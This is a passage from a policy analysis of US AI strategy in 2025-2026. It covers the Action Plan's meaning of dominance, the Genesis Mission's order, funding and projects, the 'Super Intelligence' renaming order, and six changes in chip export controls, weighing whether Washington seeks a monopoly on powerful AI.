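The officials closest to the plan mostly described winning in commercial terms. Sacks talked about 80 percent of global compute, and Krishnan talked about market share.

These definitions count technology by who made it, regardless of who owns it. If a Chinese company installs 10,000 Nvidia chips in Shanghai, the American share goes up. Krishnan suggested to Axios that the government might track how much text models generate and process on American technology, and a Chinese company using American chips could add to that total too. A government that wanted sole possession of powerful AI would probably not choose a measure that improves when its main rival buys more American equipment.

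Sacks also described the race in terms close to the plan's three pillars. He told an Amazon cloud computing conference in June 2025 that America had to out-innovate its competitors, build the most infrastructure and create the largest ecosystem. He said diffusion "is how technology companies win", and MeriTalk reported that he contrasted Washington's instinct "to restrict and to control" with Silicon Valley's wish to have people adopt its technology.

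Rubio came closest to giving an official definition of dominance when the White House (2025) released the plan. He said America must "continue to be the dominant force" in AI, and that the plan would help ensure that the world "continues to run on American technology". He was describing a supplier that already has most of the customers and wants to keep them. Kratsios and his two co-signatories expressed a similar idea in the introduction, calling for American AI to become the "gold standard" worldwide.

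The three orders Trump signed alongside the plan fit this account. They covered exporting American AI, speeding up permits for data centres and keeping what he called "woke AI" out of the federal government. Kirti Gupta, an adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in the center's *Experts React* that the export order stressed the importance of global markets for keeping America's lead.

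Ball's explanation is the most thoughtful and is less purely commercial. He said the plan was meant to maximise "American primacy" and "American geopolitical power", but he thought the best way to do that was to grow the world economy and bring other countries in. He also told 80,000 Hours that Trump might be the "most dovish president on China" for quite some time, and more willing than Biden to make a deal.

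There are reasons to be cautious about this reading. Sacks was speaking to cloud computing customers, who would naturally like to hear that selling technology is how America wins. In the same speech he said that losing the race would change the balance of power in the world "in a very unfavorable way", and that he did not want advanced chips going to America's adversaries. At another conference, Krishnan used the phrase "an insurmountable lead" to describe the administration's view of the race, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). Companies sometimes talk about market share that way, but a foreign defence ministry would have trouble interpreting the phrase as a purely commercial goal.

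### The case that it is a claim to supremacy

Many American readers saw the plan as more than a sales strategy. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, wrote on the day the plan came out that it focused on "American global AI supremacy in the race with China". She was summarising the plan for Lawfare, a national security site, rather than attacking it, which suggests that she thought "supremacy" was a fair description.

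The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, objected that the White House opened in "Full Racing Mindset". But he thought the policies were good, and his most common complaint was that they were too weak to achieve their goals. Just Security likewise found that the rhetoric broke sharply with Biden's but that much of the policy continued his, such as helping American AI companies grow and getting the government to use more AI.

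Supporters of chip controls also read the plan as something other than a sales strategy. The legal think tank LawAI welcomed the controls as a way to stay ahead in the race to develop advanced AI "before China", which involves withholding chips from China rather than selling it as many as possible.

A critic could make a fairly strong case from the text that the White House wanted more than higher software sales. It began with the goal of "unchallenged" dominance, expected military benefits from it, and wanted to keep both advanced chips and the means of making them from its adversaries. It also planned for the Pentagon to get priority access to private data centres in an emergency.

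The commercial reading fails to explain the plan's position on chip exports. If market share were the whole aim, the White House would want to sell the best American chips to China, the world's second-largest economy. Krishnan argued that selling some chips to China hurts Huawei, but the plan contains no such argument, and its only proposals on adversaries' access to chips would tighten controls.

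The biggest problem with the supremacy reading is a sentence about risk that critics have mostly overlooked. The White House argued that the government should test American frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because these risks were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would possess "in the near future". It was planning for adversaries to soon have models about as capable as today's American ones. That is compatible with wanting to stay ahead, but not with expecting to be the only country with powerful AI.

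The White House also said that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was slow adoption, especially in large organisations, rather than a shortage of models or tools. An official who thought a single breakthrough would decide everything would be unlikely to devote so much of a national strategy to job training and getting companies and government offices to use AI.

The two readings are easier to reconcile when we consider which countries each passage is about. The White House would sell American technology to allies and other countries that joined its alliance, and withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. Dominance in this sense means leading a large group of countries that use American technology, while the main rival stays outside the group and some distance behind. This is well short of a strategic monopoly, but Sacks and Krishnan's reassuring talk about customers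 describes the plan's offer to South Korea or Britain much better than its offer to China.

Even the customers may not feel secure. Ball said the biggest concern he heard from people abroad, especially in Europe, was that Americans would get angry and turn off the models. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice, and Ball said this had confirmed those fears.

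Denying the capability to others is one of the four conditions for a monopoly bid, and the plan clearly meets it. The plan doesn't state an aim of sole possession or set up a concentrated programme to build AGI. It also doesn't offer to share advanced AI with China or to accept mutual limits on it. Its only diplomatic objective that mentions China is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies such as the United Nations.

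Ball has acknowledged that the plan was "relatively silent" on AI governance in general. He said this was because the subject was politically difficult inside the administration, and because he thought much of the work belonged to Congress, while the plan covered only what the executive branch could do alone. The second reason makes sense for domestic regulation, but it doesn't explain why the plan didn't propose any talks with Beijing, which a president can open without asking Congress.

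## The Genesis Mission's order, money and results

The Energy Department, which runs the laboratories created under the Manhattan Project, was comparing AI with that project months before Trump launched the Genesis Mission. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the wartime project enriched uranium, and said the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2". That spring the department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" on social media and added, in capital letters, that the United States would win.

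Wright was a little milder when the mission began that November. In the Department of Energy's launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), he named the Manhattan Project and Apollo as times when the nation had called on its best minds and industries. He said the mission would make America "the global leader in artificial intelligence". Brandon Williams, who heads the department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, went further, saying the mission would strengthen the country's deterrents and help it keep "an unmatched strategic edge over our adversaries".

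The comparison partly reflects the Energy Department's own history, since Trump's order credits the Manhattan Project as a basis for the founding of the department and its laboratories. But some of those laboratories still design nuclear weapons, so a foreign defence ministry has more reason to worry about a new Manhattan Project there than at an agency that funds university research.

### What the order requires

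In the first paragraph of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, Trump wrote that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in developing AI. He did not say who else is in the race. The order does not mention China or AGI. It defines the mission as a national effort to apply AI to scientific discovery.

The main system the Energy Department must build is the American Science and Security Platform, which is to give researchers a single point of access to the government's supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. The platform is also meant to include robotic laboratories, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models that users can adapt to many tasks within a single field, such as chemistry.

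Suppose a chemist wants a better way to separate rare-earth metals. An agent would search past data for promising molecules and test them in simulations, and a robotic laboratory would make and measure the best ones. The results would go back into the model, which would suggest the next batch. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, calls this a "closed-loop system".

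The order also told the department to propose at least 20 scientific challenges in areas that include manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, noted that this list implicitly gives less weight to the basic sciences. The deadlines run from the day Trump signed:

| Deadline | Task for the Energy Department |
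|---|---|
| 60 days (January 23, 2026) | Propose the challenges |
| 90 days (February 22) | Identify available computing, storage and networks, including what companies can offer |
| 120 days (March 24) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 days (July 22) | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days (August 21) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

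The department must also report on progress every year, but to the president rather than the public.

These are tight deadlines for modest tasks. The last one only requires the department to "seek to" show that the platform works for one of at least 20 challenges, if it has the money. In seven places, the order makes work depend on appropriations. It commits no funding of its own, as McKenzie (2025) pointed out the next day in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*.

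The order deals with foreigners in one sentence, which directs Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to identify opportunities for international scientific collaboration "to the extent appropriate". It excludes no country by name, but it requires the "highest standards" of vetting for anyone who uses the platform and requires outside partners to comply with export controls. A Chinese state university would have little chance of meeting those conditions.

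The order's detailed instructions concern datasets, laboratories, fellowships and research challenges. None is to build a general-purpose model more capable than the companies' own, so the order would be a strange way to start a programme to build AGI. A suspicious reader could still worry because the platform must follow rules on classified information and the mission draws on "national security sites" as well as universities. Trump also wanted a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which could mean better AI in general rather than better AI for scientists.

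### The first year's work

*DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the department published 26 challenges on February 12, 2026. Gil said in Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) that the intended results include quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

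The overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year. That would be a remarkable achievement and a real strategic advantage, but it would be hard to verify because there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. Rivals would also have years to see the advantage growing and respond, unlike the sudden advantage that a working superintelligence might give.

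Companies joined quickly, and in December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. A wider consortium had about 40 members by July 2026 and about 70 by November, according to Gil in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

The department also started funding the platform in December 2025, announcing $320 million in awards, mostly to national laboratories. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that $40 million of this would go to an American Science Cloud, which stores models and data and distributes them to researchers. Another $30 million would go to a group led by Argonne National Laboratory to build "self-improving AI models" for science and engineering.

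Many AI researchers would find "self-improving" the most worrying term in the programme, because they fear AI that designs ever better versions of itself. But the Argonne models are for particular scientific fields, and $30 million is far too little to train a model that could compete with those of the leading companies.

Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) show that in March 2026 a group of its experts was still working out how to vet users and protect the platform from hackers. Wilkinson reported that the department had unveiled the platform by its first anniversary. Gil said making old datasets usable for AI would still take a "huge amount of effort". That is an obstacle because the order treats the government's data as the mission's great asset, and a model can't learn much from decades of measurements in incompatible formats.

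The Department of Energy announced the first large group of research projects on July 22, 2026. Universities led 168 of the 278 winning teams, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest project was a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. All the winners were to get access to the platform, including AI models "made available through industry partners".

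That last detail matters for the question of monopoly because the government is a user of frontier models in the Genesis Mission, and the companies that make them also sell them to the public. Genesis may produce better models of proteins or fusion plasma, but the most capable general models still come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first year's total at 297 projects, although the numbers it had announced add up to 296. The larger awards include the following:

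- Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its SPARC fusion machine, which the company can use to plan and improve the machine's operation.
- The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to help engineer hardier crops.
- MIT will use AI to speed up calculations about the particles inside atomic nuclei.
- Fermilab will design chips that can survive in space, under heavy radiation and in extreme cold.

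Chips that survive radiation have obvious military uses, but these are mostly the kinds of projects a science agency would have funded anyway, though with less AI. It is too early to expect many discoveries, because by the mission's first anniversary the July teams had worked for at most four months, and less if grant negotiations delayed them.

In June 2026 the department also agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

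### What the $5 billion counts

On the day of the July awards, Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. That is a total of commitments by about 15 agencies, according to Wilkinson, and Congress has not appropriated $5 billion for Genesis. The Energy Department chose the 278 winning projects from a call worth $293 million, but headlines put the $5 billion next to them, and *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) described the money as funding those projects.

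An agency can commit money to Genesis by directing research it already funds towards the mission's challenges. The total therefore doesn't show how much extra the government is spending because of the mission, and that extra amount could be a small part of the total.

Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in compute, access to models, and tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to bill for use. Donated tokens probably cost a company much less than the price it charges customers. So the total of the two figures, about $7.5 billion, is best treated as an upper limit on the value of the promises rather than a budget.

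Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027. In November 2026 the Senate's appropriations committee recommended capping Genesis-related work across three offices at about $467.8 million. No final bill had passed by early December, and a temporary law that expires on December 11 was funding the department at the previous year's levels.

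"We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson, adding that he didn't like complaining about it. He told Axios that Congress needs to write the mission into law. Gil describes Genesis as a decade-long project, but a later president could cancel an executive order in a day.

### The dispute over diverted research funds

The sharpest argument in Washington about Genesis is over whose money it uses. In an anniversary interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission.

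Scientists had been worried since before the launch. On November 20, 2025, the department announced an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in a two-paragraph press release. The science journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the department would carve the new office out of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, which has a budget of about $8.2 billion a year.

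The published figures partly support the critics. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, counted $320 million in awards for the platform and a $294 million call for the challenges. It found that most of this money came out of the department's regular appropriations. Trump's 2025 tax and spending law provided $150 million in new money for civilian AI in science and $115 million for the nuclear security agency. Even if all $265 million had gone to the platform and the challenges, it would have covered about 43 percent of their $614 million total. The rest had to come from money that the department could have spent on other research.

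That doesn't prove Gil wrong. A fusion laboratory that gets a Genesis grant is still doing fusion research, so Gil could reasonably say that the money has stayed in its field. But a physicist who has no use for AI and loses a grant will call it diversion. Settling the dispute would require a list of what each office gave up, which the Genesis totals don't provide.

The administration's 2027 budget request strengthened the critics' case. It would fund the new AI office while cutting the fusion science division by 6 percent and the advanced computing division by 1 percent. It would also close a facility that measures how the atmosphere absorbs and emits radiation, AIP reported. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, said in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the money for Genesis was a good thing, but that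 he worried about cuts elsewhere.

Many scientists want money for both Genesis and core research. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents researchers in universities, industry and the national laboratories, asked for an extra $600 million for a group of national missions that includes Genesis. Its top priority was still core research, for which it wanted another $400 million.

This dispute should reassure a rival. General Groves had first claim on scarce materials across the country during the Second World War, whereas Gil has to ask Congress for money and explain which part of the science budget paid for his grants.

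### How large Genesis is beside the AI companies

The wartime benchmark of 0.4 percent of GDP would be roughly $120 billion in today's economy. The $5 billion of agency commitments is about 4 percent of that amount, and the Senate committee's ceiling is less than 0.5 percent of it.

The companies plan to spend far more. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to make $175–185 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. Still, at its planned rate, Amazon would take about nine days to spend as much as federal agencies have committed to Genesis.

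The gap in compute is smaller but still large. In October 2025 the Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle announced two machines for Argonne: Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Solstice, with 100,000. xAI already had about 200,000 AI chips at its Memphis data centre in 2025, though many were an older type. Hundreds of scientific projects also have to share the government's machines, while a company can devote most of a data centre to training one model.

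Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that a national project could carry out a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027. It assumed that the government would pool the private sector's AI resources and spend a share of GDP comparable to the peaks of earlier national programmes.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so the larger run would take about 2 × 10²⁹. If each chip in Solstice did a useful 10¹⁵ operations a second, all 100,000 together would do 10²⁰, and the larger run would take 2 × 10⁹ seconds, or more than 60 years. At that rate, Solstice could repeat GPT-4's training in under three days. Solstice is a very powerful scientific computer, but it falls far short of the national AGI project that Epoch had in mind.

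These comparisons are only partly reassuring, because they also show that the decisive work is happening at the companies. A Chinese analyst who wants to know how close the United States is to AGI would learn little from the Genesis budget and much more from the companies' spending. The important question is then how much control Washington has over those companies, and whether it would use the platform and its agreements with them to gain more.

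### Three programmes side by side

The Genesis order borrows the Manhattan Project's name for urgency, but the commission's 2024 proposal has more in common with the original.

| | Manhattan Project | The commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | A usable atomic bomb | Race to AGI and acquire it | Double the productivity of American research in ten years |
| Owner | The US government | Not stated; the government would contract with companies | The Energy Department runs the platform; companies supply frontier models |
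| Secrecy | Officials hid the purpose from the public and most workers | Not stated | Public challenges and awards; classified work is possible |
| Money | $2.2 billion up to the start of 1947, when a civilian commission took over | No figure | Agencies have committed over $5 billion; companies offer $2.5 billion, mostly in services |
| End product | A weapon | An AGI capability | A research platform, scientific models and whatever the projects discover |
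| Openness to foreigners | British and Canadian scientists took part | Not mentioned | A partnership with Japan; strict vetting of users |

The Manhattan Project's budget would be about $30–50 billion in today's dollars, six to ten times what federal agencies have committed to Genesis. The two amounts look similar only if inflation is ignored.

The most important difference is the end product. The first country to build a working bomb gains an advantage at that moment, and the commission expected something like this from AGI. If Genesis succeeds, the United States will get better reactors, materials and chips one at a time over many years, with no single moment of advantage. Other countries could copy some of them, particularly if scientists publish their work. Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued for this in the journal Science the day after the launch, in an article that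 McKenzie described. They called for open-source models, and for methods and data that the public can check.

Openness to allies is weaker evidence than it may seem. The United States built the atomic bomb with British help, but a 1946 law stopped the country from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The Japanese partnership shows that Washington does not want to keep all of Genesis for itself today. Washington might still withhold a decisive technology from Japan if the mission produced one, and the partnership offers China nothing.

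The military side of Genesis gives a rival the best reason to keep watching. The department said at the launch that it would use AI to make sure the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable, and to speed up work on materials for defence. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so its weapons laboratories rely heavily on simulation, which better AI and faster computers would improve. Keeping old warheads reliable does not threaten another country's ability to retaliate, but research on sensors or missile defence might. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether scientists were doing that research on the same machines.

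On the public record, Genesis is a large programme led by one department, but it isn't aimed at AGI or superintelligence, so it doesn't meet the working test's condition about a concentrated programme. A future president who wanted a national AGI project could still build on it, because the department is learning how to connect private models, government data and secure computers.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

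On September 29, 2026, Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". He had suggested the new name at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), about 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and the order mentions no other consultation.

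The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and it can't change the wording of laws. For now, SI has the same legal definition as AI, but Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new definition for Congress and say whether it should replace the statutory one. Giella was still quoting the AI definition on December 6.

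If Kratsios keeps the old definition in that draft, SI will remain a new name for all AI. If he limits the term to systems that outperform people, many programmes that now carry the label will no longer fit it.

In explaining the order, Trump also went beyond its definition and made a claim about what the technology can do. He wrote that today's most advanced systems do far more than the old name suggests and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". The version he posted online carried his signature and those of six technology executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. He signed the order hours after nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders came to the White House for lunch to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026).

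The definition describes ordinary AI, but a foreign analyst who reads the explanation and the signatures could conclude that the president and the heads of the leading companies had announced a joint effort to build superintelligence.

The government's AI website makes this mistake even easier. The White House wrote in its July 2025 Action Plan that the United States was in a race for global dominance in artificial intelligence. The website, now titled *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race "to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". The new term is in lower case there, so readers may not realize it is an official label. To anyone who knows the usual meaning of superintelligence, the sentence sounds like an open bid for monopoly.

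This sentence is almost certainly the old one with one term replaced. The next sentence still has the country with the largest "SI ecosystem" setting global standards, which makes sense for software but very little sense for superintelligence. The initiatives listed below are an education programme, a competition for schoolchildren and a pledge to America's youth.

Translation into Chinese removes the remaining clues that distinguish "Super Intelligence" from "superintelligence", because Chinese has no capital letters and 超级智能 is the natural translation of both. A translator would have to add a note to distinguish them, and a short news item or intelligence summary may have no room for one.

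Other agencies use phrases that are just as misleading out of context. The State Department calls Pax Silica, its AI supply chain initiative, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence". There is also a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recent work includes guidance for companies on complying with the law, but in translation its name could easily sound like a spy agency's project to build a superhuman machine.

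American officials don't use the term consistently either. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier models close to real superintelligence. If Congress does as he predicts, "SI" will mean any AI in an Energy Department document and something close to superintelligence in a congressional one, so a foreign reader would have to check which branch of government wrote it.

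Trump uses both meanings. On December 4 he defended the name as more accurate, then said the technology "might be too super" at times, so people had to be a little careful with it.

There is no public sign that the order changed anything in the Genesis Mission except its vocabulary. In July the department described the winning teams' work as "AI-enabled", and in October it used "SI" for the same kind of research on the same list of challenges. Half of the 12 larger projects announced in October still have "AI" in their titles. For example, the "Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization" at the University of California Irvine will create what the department calls an SI platform to map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.

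## How Washington has treated rivals' access to AI

The Trump administration's actions are better evidence of its aims than its vocabulary is. Trump could easily rename AI, but he can't keep it from China without giving up American sales or straining relations with countries that trade with both sides. The administration's actions also bear more directly on the question of monopoly, because a state can only have a monopoly if it keeps others out.

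The Manhattan Project included a serious attempt at monopoly. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by General Groves, to buy as much of the world's uranium as they could. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI, and a government that wanted sole possession of powerful AI would be very unlikely to sell good ones to its main rival.

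### Six changes in chip policy

| Date | Step | Effect on access | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's diffusion rule sets up worldwide licensing for AI chips | Tighter, including for countries other than China | Keep the most advanced AI among trusted countries and stop smuggling |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Tighter | The chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
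| May 2025 | The Trump administration declines to enforce the diffusion rule | Looser, mainly for third countries | The rule burdened American companies and offended partners |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales can resume, with 15 percent of revenue going to the government | Looser | The chip is outdated, and sales keep Chinese developers on American technology |
| December 2025–January 2026 | China can buy the much better H200 under licence | Much looser | Sales support American jobs, and the newest chips stay off limits |
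| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence for chips they will use to serve large Chinese customers | Tighter | Renting had become a way around the controls |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as having expanded gradually since then, "albeit in fits and starts". The law firm thinks they are meant to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use for frontier models, whether military or civilian. If that is right, Washington is trying to slow Chinese commercial AI as well as Chinese weapons.

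The diffusion rule, which Biden's officials issued a week before he left office, went furthest. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while most other countries faced limits, typically equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed shut out. The rule also required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad.

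Enforcing the rule would have given Washington a say over most of the world's large AI data centres. It came closer to rationing AI than any other step in the table. Biden, who talked about norms, issued it, and Trump, who talked about dominance, dropped it. BIS announced that decision in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, but did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime it was unclear which parts still applied.

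BIS also warned companies in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the main Chinese alternative, could break American export law. It issued the warning on the same day it made American chips easier for third countries to buy.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just within the limits Biden set in 2023. The new licence requirement in April 2025 led the company to take a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. Three months later, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that America wanted to sell the Chinese enough for their developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

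Lutnick's explanation suggests that he wanted China to have somewhat worse AI and to keep needing American suppliers, rather than to have no powerful AI. In August Trump added a 15 percent cut for the government, which gave Washington a financial interest in selling more.

Trump went much further in December 2025, allowing approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, with 25 percent going to the US government. He excluded the company's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. In January, BIS issued a rule to consider export applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The seller must ship no more than half as many chips to China as to the United States, show that American customers have enough supply, and let an independent American laboratory test the chips. The chips are made in Taiwan, so they enter the United States for testing, and the government collects its 25 percent as an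 import tariff.

BIS measures chips by their "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20 scores about 2,400 and a Blackwell B200 about 36,000. Within eight months, Washington went from blocking the H20 to permitting the H200, which is more than six times as powerful but less than half as powerful as the best chip on sale.

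The January rule capped this more lenient treatment at a TPP of 21,000. If Washington keeps that cap, the gap between the chips Americans can buy and those Chinese buyers can get will grow as Nvidia releases faster ones, even if no tougher policy is announced.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that in November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. He said Trump had taken "a very firm line" and that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. Washington can fairly claim credit for offering the chips, but the offer has done little to spread compute because China has mostly declined it.

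### The November 2026 rule on renting

The commission noted in 2024 that Chinese companies were renting restricted chips from foreign cloud providers. BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on physical shipments.

Anyone exporting or transferring advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which can cover several data centres linked to work as one. The licence requirement also applies if the owner starts serving Chinese customers later. Data centres already providing that much compute had 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

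Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. At 40 percent of peak speed, a reasonable rate for training, the 760 H200s would need about two years to repeat the training of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Without a licence, Chinese companies can still rent enough compute to run experiments or serve a modest number of customers, but far too little to train a frontier model.

The rule also affects Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. A contract factory must presume that an advanced chip from a designer without American approval is a restricted data-centre chip, and BIS has narrowed the ways to show otherwise.

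Washington now licenses H200 sales to China and restricts rentals of chips in third countries. This is almost the opposite of what the commission recommended in 2025, which was to rent chips to China instead of selling them. The United States loses control of a chip once China buys it, so the current policy is a poor way to keep control over Chinese AI, though it may do more to limit how much compute China gets.

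One explanation is that different officials want different things. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation. Bessent had openly disagreed with Lutnick over chip restrictions, though he told CNBC that everyone was committed to following the president's instructions. There may be no single plan behind all six steps, even if an analyst in Beijing looks for one.

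The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips and export controls were still in dispute. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the two countries' détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

The six steps are consistent with an effort to keep China one or two generations of chips behind. This denies Chinese laboratories the best hardware, which hurts those that need it. But China can still legally buy chips that would have been the best in the world in early 2024, which is hard to reconcile with wanting sole possession of powerful AI. The best counterargument is that officials may think second-best chips can't produce a decisive capability, in which case selling them would be compatible with a monopoly bid. Washington's response to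 a Chinese model that overtook the American ones would be better evidence of its aims than anything it has done so far.

### Exporting the American "stack"

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to help companies sell the whole AI "stack" abroad as one package, including chips, data centres, networks, models, security and applications. In the order's opening, quoted in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), Trump wrote that America must ensure its AI technologies, standards and governance models "are adopted worldwide" to strengthen relationships with allies and secure "our continued technological dominance".

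In their proposals, companies name the countries they want to sell to and the federal help they need, which can include loans, guarantees, insurance and equity stakes. Trump did not list eligible or excluded countries, but every package must comply with export controls, so China can't buy the full package.

Suppose Kenya's health ministry bought its hospitals a package containing a data centre with Nvidia chips, an American model and software for reading X-rays. The technology would have spread to people who didn't have it, but Kenya would need American companies for replacement chips and better models. If the model was closed, its maker could also switch it off. An open-weight model would leave the ministry much freer, because it could keep running its own copy whatever Washington did.

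A country that buys chips, cloud services and models separately might run a cheap Chinese model on Nvidia hardware. Selling them as a complete package leaves less room for that. The programme both spreads AI and makes its buyers more dependent, and a country with no realistic way of building its own frontier model might reasonably accept that trade-off.

### Pax Silica

In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with the compound that silicon is made from. Jacob Helberg, the former commissioner who said that China was "racing towards AGI", leads it as under secretary of state for economic affairs.

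Countries join by signing a declaration, which is much looser than a treaty. They promise to coordinate on supply chains, rely less on suppliers that could coerce them, and protect sensitive technology. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. In practice Washington chooses whom to invite. China is not a member, and the promise to rely less on coercive suppliers is plainly about China, which refines most of the world's rare earths.

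The United States would struggle to use Pax Silica to build a monopoly of its own because it depends too heavily on its partners. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and materials for chipmaking. Either country could seriously damage an American programme by withholding these supplies. This may not reassure a Chinese official much, since China is no better off if the United States and its allies shut it out together than if the United States does so alone.

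Membership doesn't guarantee generous treatment either. In November 2026 BIS put new licence requirements on AI chips going to Singapore, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that companies there would divert them. It exempted qualifying companies headquartered in the United States if the exporters reported their sales. So a Singaporean cloud company has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor operating in Singapore may not have to. The rule made American technology easier to get for American companies than for an ally's, although Washington says it wants its partners to adopt that technology.

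### The June 2026 directives on frontier models

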